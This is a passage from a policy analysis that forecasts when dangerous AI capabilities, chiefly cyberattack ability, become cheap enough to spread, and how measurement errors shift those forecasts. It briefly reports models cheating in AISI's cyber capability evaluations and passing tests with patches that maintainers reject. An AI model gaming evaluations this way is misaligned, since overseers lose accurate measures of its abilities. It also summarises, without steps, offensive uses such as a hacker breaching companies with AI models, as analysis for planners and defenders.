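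Extra training or better software could bring parity sooner. *CyberFactory* (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 for security work and raised its score on CyberGym from 29.6% to 58.1%, 14.8 points above GLM-5.2. CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw and tests whether it can trigger a crash, so the gain does not show that the model can find flaws or write complete exploits. Booz Allen found that a Claude Sonnet model scored only 13 alone but reached a level comparable with Mythos when attack software linked it to hacking tools. It therefore argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing models in isolation understates the risk.

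Knowing when other models will match Mythos is also not enough to predict when attacks will happen. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag between releases, the time a particular group needs to obtain a good enough substitute, and actual attacks. A group may not need a model as capable as Mythos. Lawfare argues that open-weight models already help experts find flaws faster, even though they cannot run whole campaigns unaided. It also cites a report on a single hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two closed models that were on sale before Anthropic announced Mythos.

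## How measurement errors change proliferation forecasts

To predict from a price trend when a capability will spread, a planner has to know who can afford it now and how fast everyone else is catching up. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of capability takes less money to reach each year, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that the same money buys a higher level each year, so the leading actors also advance.

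Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train, and the cost of reaching any level of capability falls tenfold each year. A company with $30 million can reach it after about 18 months, and a group with $1 million can reach it after three years. By then, the first developer can spend $1 billion to reach a level that would have cost $1 trillion at the start. This is why Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to encounter most dangerous capabilities first.

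They also describe exceptions. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy about two decades ago, so a leader gains little from spending more on them, and others catch up. A dangerous capability could also appear first in a small specialised model. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of GPT-3's training computation. And a developer that doesn't test thoroughly may not notice what its model can do, so a forecast that uses the announcement as its starting date would start late.

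### From a price to a date

Suppose a task costs C when a model can first do it, an actor can pay B, and the price falls by a factor of r each year. After T years the task costs C / rᵀ. Setting this equal to B and taking logarithms gives the wait:

T = ln(C / B) / ln(r).

If the task costs $10,000 and the actor can pay $10, the gap is a thousandfold and its logarithm is 6.91.

| Rate | Log rate | Wait for a tenfold gap | Wait for a thousandfold gap |
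|---|---|---|---|
| 13x a year (Epoch AI, 2026) | 2.56 | 0.9 years | 2.7 years |
| 5x a year (low end of the MIT estimate) | 1.61 | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Log rate of 0.51 (Zhu) | 0.51 | 4.5 years | 13.5 years |

These rates measure different things. The first two are for the cost of running test questions on the most cost-effective models, while Zhu's is for the quality-adjusted posted price per token across all models on sale. An attacker will look for the cheapest model that works, so the 13.5-year wait shouldn't reassure a planner.

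Zhu also did not establish that the price per completed task fell, but this doesn't contradict the 13x figure, because that part of the study covers only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data.

Forecasts for a group that has to train its own model need another rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate, from 231 language models, that the computation needed to train to a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate (a log rate of 0.99, or 2.7x a year), the computation needed falls a thousandfold in seven years. If chip performance per dollar also improves by 49% a year, the training cost in dollars falls a thousandfold in about five years.

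Uncertainty about how fast prices fall shifts the latest forecast date more than the earliest. The MIT group estimates that the price of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond falls 5.3x a year, with an interval of 2.4x to 11.5x. A thousandfold fall would take 4.1 years at the central rate, 2.8 years at the fastest rate and 7.9 years at the slowest.

The formula also assumes that the whole cost falls. If a part h stays fixed and only the model's part m falls, the wait becomes

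T = ln(m / (B − h)) / ln(r),

and an actor who can pay no more than h never gets there. In the earlier software example, an accepted patch cost $10 for the model and $40 for human review. At 13x a year, someone with $45 waits three months, someone with $41 waits 11 months, and someone with $40 waits forever. An attack that needs physical materials has a similar floor. Pilz and colleagues suggest raising it, through controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

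### New capabilities and the size of the gap

The time it takes for a capability level to fall to a given price also depends on how long ago that level was first reached. Roodman and Bye found that the quarterly price decline slows from 66% to 32% over a level's first two years.

If the annual rate of decline in log price falls linearly from 4.32 to 1.54 over two years, as in the earlier calculation, the total fall in log price after t years is 4.32t − 0.695t². A tenfold gap closes when this total reaches 2.30, after 0.59 years. The total is 5.86 after two years, so a thousandfold gap needs a further fall of 1.05. If the rate then stays at 1.54, that takes another 0.68 years, and the gap closes after about 2.7 years.

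The quarterly percentage could instead fall linearly. The log rate at time t is then −4 ln(0.34 + 0.17t), which adds up to 5.54 over two years.

| Gap | Constant 13x a year | Log rate slides evenly | Percentage slides evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 0.90 years | 0.59 years | 0.61 years |
| Thousandfold | 2.7 years | 2.7 years | 2.9 years |
| Ten-thousandfold | 3.6 years | 4.2 years | 4.4 years |

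The average rate therefore gives a date almost four months too late for a new capability that needs to become only ten times cheaper. It works well for a thousandfold gap, but only because the effects of the fast early price decline and the slower later one happen to cancel out at about that size.

The longer waits depend on what happens after two years, which the published figures don't cover. If the log rate kept declining along the same line, the price would stop falling after 3.1 years, at about 1/820 of its starting level, so a thousandfold gap would never close.

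### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

Some measurement errors make every price in a series wrong by the same factor. If the true price is k times the measured one and prices fall by a factor of r each year, the wait for the price to reach a given level is ln(k) / ln(r) years longer than forecast, no matter how far the price has to fall. If the true price is twice the measured one, the wait grows by about three months when prices fall 13x a year, five months at 5x, and 16 months at about 1.7x (a log rate of 0.51).

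The larger the price gap, the more an error in the rate of decline delays the forecast date. If prices fall 5x a year and the planner assumes 13x, every wait is 59% longer than forecast. This adds six months for a tenfold gap, 1.6 years for a thousandfold gap and 3.2 years for a millionfold gap. For large gaps, the rate is therefore the planner's main concern. For a tenfold gap, the starting price can matter more, since a tenfold error in it either doubles the wait or removes it.

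An error in the price level distorts the trend when it affects only one end of a series. If the first price is too high by a factor of k and the series lasts L years, the estimated log rate of decline is too high by ln(k) / L. A tenfold error therefore adds 2.30 to the log rate over one year and 0.77 over three. For example, in a series using the o3 preview's scores on ARC-AGI-1, a tenfold change in the assumed token price raised the estimated yearly fall from 58x to 730x.

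### The cases compared

The table converts the main measurement errors into errors in forecast timing. The conversions use a price decline of 13x a year for errors in the price level, and a thousandfold price gap for errors in the trend unless the row gives a different gap.

| Pitfall and case | Measured size | Effect on the forecast | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One borderline score sets the price (Phi 4 on GPQA Diamond) | 880x a year instead of 150x | 1.0 years instead of 1.4 | too early |
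| Price per token instead of per run (Epoch AI in 2025, against the MIT estimate) | 50x a year instead of 5.3x | 1.8 years instead of 4.1 | usually too early |
| Suspected contamination (Zhu) | log rate of 0.51 instead of 0.34 | 14 years instead of 20 | too early, if later models are more contaminated |
| Applying the rate for old levels to a new one (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7x a year instead of 75x at first | 1.5 years instead of 0.6 for a tenfold gap | too late |
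| Code passes tests but maintainers reject it (SWE-bench Verified) | true price 2 times as high | 3 months | too early |
| Cheating (Kouremetis's cybersecurity test) | true price 1.6 times as high | 2 months | too early |
| A specialised system sets the price (ARC-AGI-1) | price of general ability 11 times as high | 11 months | too early for general ability |
| Developer's own tests of an open-weight model (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | lag of 2 months instead of 8 | 6 months | too early |
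| Small token budget (AISI's cyber tasks) | 2-hour tasks instead of 14-hour tasks | about 13 months | too late |
| Posted price above the cost of running the model | not measured | 3 months if the true cost is half | too late |

The largest error in the table, the 900-fold rate, moves the date by less than five months, because a thousandfold gap closes in little over a year at either 880x or 150x. The smaller difference between log rates of 0.51 and 0.34 moves the date by almost seven years, so small errors in slow rates deserve more attention than they usually get.

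Two rows need caution. The 50x and 5.3x figures also come from different dates and numbers of models, so counting tokens explains only part of the gap. For contamination, Zhu could not rule out, using the planned method, that the two rates were the same.

Adding up the rows would count some errors twice. Maintainers would probably reject a patch that passes the tests by cheating, for example, and a model that has memorised answers may look much like one that developers have tuned to the test.

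### Errors that make a forecast too late

Weak test set-ups understate what a model can do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) warns that its results may generally underestimate what models can do at best. On SWE-bench, AISI compared models using a basic scaffold with the best agents from outside developers. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The newest model with a basic scaffold typically did not match the best agent from the previous generation, so a planner who tested only basic set-ups would have dated each ability at least a generation late. The difference had shrunk by AISI's latest tests, perhaps because the benchmark was saturating.

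The table's estimate for small token budgets comes from AISI's cyber tasks. Going from two-hour to 14-hour tasks takes 2.8 doublings in task length, or about 13 months at one doubling every 4.7 months. An attacker with a larger token budget than the testers would have the ability about a year before the tests showed it.

Posted prices can also be higher than what a determined user pays, because sellers offer discounts such as the batch and stored-prompt rates that Zhu lists. OpenAI's single 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna matched seven and a half months of decline at the 13x trend. Users who run downloaded weights avoid the seller's margin, but they may pay more per token than a large company if their hardware sits idle for most of the day.

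AISI's results probably contain errors in both directions, and nobody has published the net effect. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which would make models look more capable than they are. In its comparison of open and closed models that month, AISI said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it had not tuned its set-up for them.

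### The international report's range for 2030

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training efficiency improves about 3x a year, but says that existing studies can't rule out anything from 2x to 6x. It adds that if progress continued at the top of that range, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less computation by 2030.

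That conclusion seems too low for its own assumption. A reduction of 6x a year over the four years from early 2026 to early 2030 comes to about 1,300-fold. A reduction of 10 to 100 times corresponds to 1.8x to 3.2x a year, nearer the bottom of the range. A regulator who took the published figure as the worst case would be planning for something close to the central estimate.

Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations in their report, but they conclude that regulators need rules that can adapt to rapid changes in the rate of progress. For such rules, the trend error matters far more than any of the level errors. Bengio and colleagues also warn that researchers poorly understand how benchmark scores relate to real-world performance, so even a perfect forecast of scores would leave the consequences uncertain.

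### Preparation time and adaptation buffers

AISI bases its advice to defenders on the open-weight lag, which narrowed from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. This estimate hardly depends on prices, but an error in deciding which older model an open-weight model matches would change the advice. Developers' own tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag at about two months, which is too short for most defenders to do much.

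In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the same kind of interval an adaptation buffer. Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. Toner accepts that a single attack could be catastrophic but doubts that such controls can last. Once a fixed capability exists, it keeps getting cheaper, so the controls would have to cover more and more people and smaller and smaller computers. Toner would use the interval to prepare, for example by helping infrastructure companies improve their security and stockpiling protective equipment.

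*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommends reducing the harm from a given spread of a capability, with measures that avoid, defend against or remedy harmful uses.

The buffer before a dangerous capability becomes widely affordable is long enough only if it exceeds the time needed to recognise the danger and prepare. Suppose recognition and preparation take three years in total, and the price must fall a thousandfold to reach that point. Credible estimates of the price decline include 13x and 5x a year. At 13x, the preparations finish about four months too late, while at 5x they finish more than a year early.

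An adversary may also get the capability without waiting for its price to fall. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models theft, distillation, independent development and a rival's release as separate routes, each with a constant chance of opening per unit of time. The adversary takes whichever opens first, so the rates add. If three routes have average waits of 2.7, 2 and 4 years, their rates are 0.37, 0.50 and 0.25 a year. These add up to 1.12 a year, so the average wait for the first route to open is under 11 months. Real routes are not independent, but a forecast based on any single route will still tend to put the adversary's access too late.

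The same model shows how much a better forecast is worth to defenders who get early access. Let μ be the rate at which they deploy protection, λ the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ the time until public release. The probability that defenders deploy first is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In the paper's baseline, adversaries take 1.05 years on average, so λ is 0.95. If defenders take six months on average (μ = 2) and public release comes after six months, the probability that defenders finish first is 52%. Doubling the adversaries' average time raises it only to 57%, while halving the defenders' average time raises it to 74%. With these numbers, the speed of repairs matters more to a planner than a twofold error in the forecast.

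### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws single out models by the computation used to train them. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. GPT-4 was the first model to exceed that threshold, according to Pilz and colleagues. Two and a half years later, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored well above GPT-4, though its training used only about an eighteenth of the threshold amount.

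*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model can be trained with less computation than the regulatory threshold, regulators have to lower the threshold. Eventually such training would fit on small clusters that nobody monitors, and once a single consumer chip was enough, this kind of regulation would probably become infeasible.

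The date at which a capability comes within reach of a single gaming card depends heavily on which estimate is used. Suppose one card can perform 3 × 10²¹ useful operations in a year, ignoring its limited memory. A capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would come within its reach in about seven years if the number of operations required falls 3x a year, and in two years if it falls 60x a year.

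The legal threshold is set in computing operations, so posted prices are irrelevant here. The errors that matter are contamination, tuning to benchmarks and distillation, which can make a small model appear to have reproduced a large one's ability from scratch. If a regulator lowered the threshold 16x a year when the operations needed for a given ability were falling only 3x a year, the threshold would be about 28 times too low after two years and would cover many harmless models.

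Whether a training computation threshold should rise or fall over time also depends on its purpose. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Training computation for the largest models has grown about 5x a year, so a threshold meant to cover only the leading models has to rise. A threshold meant to cover every model as capable as GPT-4 has to fall. A threshold fixed at 10²⁵ operations gradually becomes wrong for both purposes.

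### What is already available elsewhere

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. A company deciding whether to release weights can ask how much the release would add to the danger from models and other technologies that people already have. Bengio and colleagues call this added danger the marginal risk and say it is complex to estimate in practice.

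If a cheap open model seems to have a dangerous skill, a new release with the same skill appears to add no danger. That conclusion depends on whether the existing model really has the skill, and the rate at which prices fall matters little. In Fort's test of a FreeBSD flaw, gpt-oss-20b reported the flaw every time in the vulnerable code, but also every time in the repaired code. A company that had looked only at the first result would have concluded too early that the skill was already widespread.

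Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk accumulate. If each of ten releases raises the total risk by 5%, which might seem acceptable each time, the total ends up 63% higher. Companies that compare each release only with the one before will miss the cumulative increase.

### When one success is enough

For some attackers, price hardly matters. A full-length run on AISI's simulated company network cost at most $85 with every model AISI priced. On narrower tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 both always solved, AISI paid $15.17 a task with Opus and $6.12 with GLM. A criminal group with $10,000 can already afford hundreds of such tasks. In the waiting-time formula, C is then smaller than B, so the logarithm is negative and a further fall in price does not shorten the wait. Such a group is limited by whether it can get a model that is able to do the job.

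Average scores are a poor guide in that situation. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, although its average run got only about halfway. If the true chance of success is one in ten and attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. At an assumed $50 each, they would cost $1,100.

One success in ten attempts leaves the true success rate very uncertain, with a standard 95% interval of about 0.25% to 45%. At 0.25%, the same 90% chance of success would take about 920 attempts and cost $46,000, which a well-funded group could still pay. The assumption that attempts are independent is a bigger weakness, since a model may fail at the same step every time. Defenders of a real network might also notice an attacker long before the 22nd attempt.

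Price determines how many people can attempt an attack. Suppose each actor with access to a capability has a 0.1% chance a year of carrying out a successful attack. With ten such actors, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is 1%. With a thousand, it is 63%. Price therefore affects the total risk, at least while it still excludes some people, even though it hardly matters for a single well-funded attacker. Price also limits attackers who profit from volume, such as those who scan thousands of companies for one weakness.

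### Whether to plan on the early date

A planner who accepts both 13x and 5x as plausible has to choose a date between 2.7 and 4.3 years away for a thousandfold gap. The case for the early date is that preparing too late would do much more harm than preparing too early. Preparing too early means paying for some protection before society needs it, while preparing too late may let an attack succeed that preparation would have stopped, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

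Let p be the probability that the early date is right, L the loss that preparation would then prevent, c the yearly cost of being prepared, and D the number of years between the dates. Planning on the early date is worthwhile if

p × L > c × D.

If protection costs $100 million a year and the preventable loss is $5 billion, 1.6 extra years of protection cost $160 million and are worth buying if they have more than about a 3% chance of preventing the loss. These numbers are invented, but such a low threshold is typical for rare and very large losses.

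Planning around the earliest published date can do damage. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed, but acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. Most of the measured errors also make forecasts too early, so a planner who always takes the earliest date may be relying on the most distorted number. Repeated false alarms would also make later warnings less credible.

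Restrictions can also put defenders at a disadvantage. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* shows that if adversaries find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, withholding a model gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders get. That alone doesn't justify releasing the model, since release also helps casual attackers who would never have found a substitute. In the paper's simulations, each of four policies, from controlled access to minimally restricted release, performed best under some assumptions.

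The early date is therefore easiest to defend for measures that help even if the forecast is wrong. Repairing software, keeping offline backups and monitoring for disease outbreaks all reduce harm from attackers who don't use AI. If a restriction also keeps defenders from using a model, c in the inequality has to include their losses, and the early date may be the better choice only at a much higher probability.
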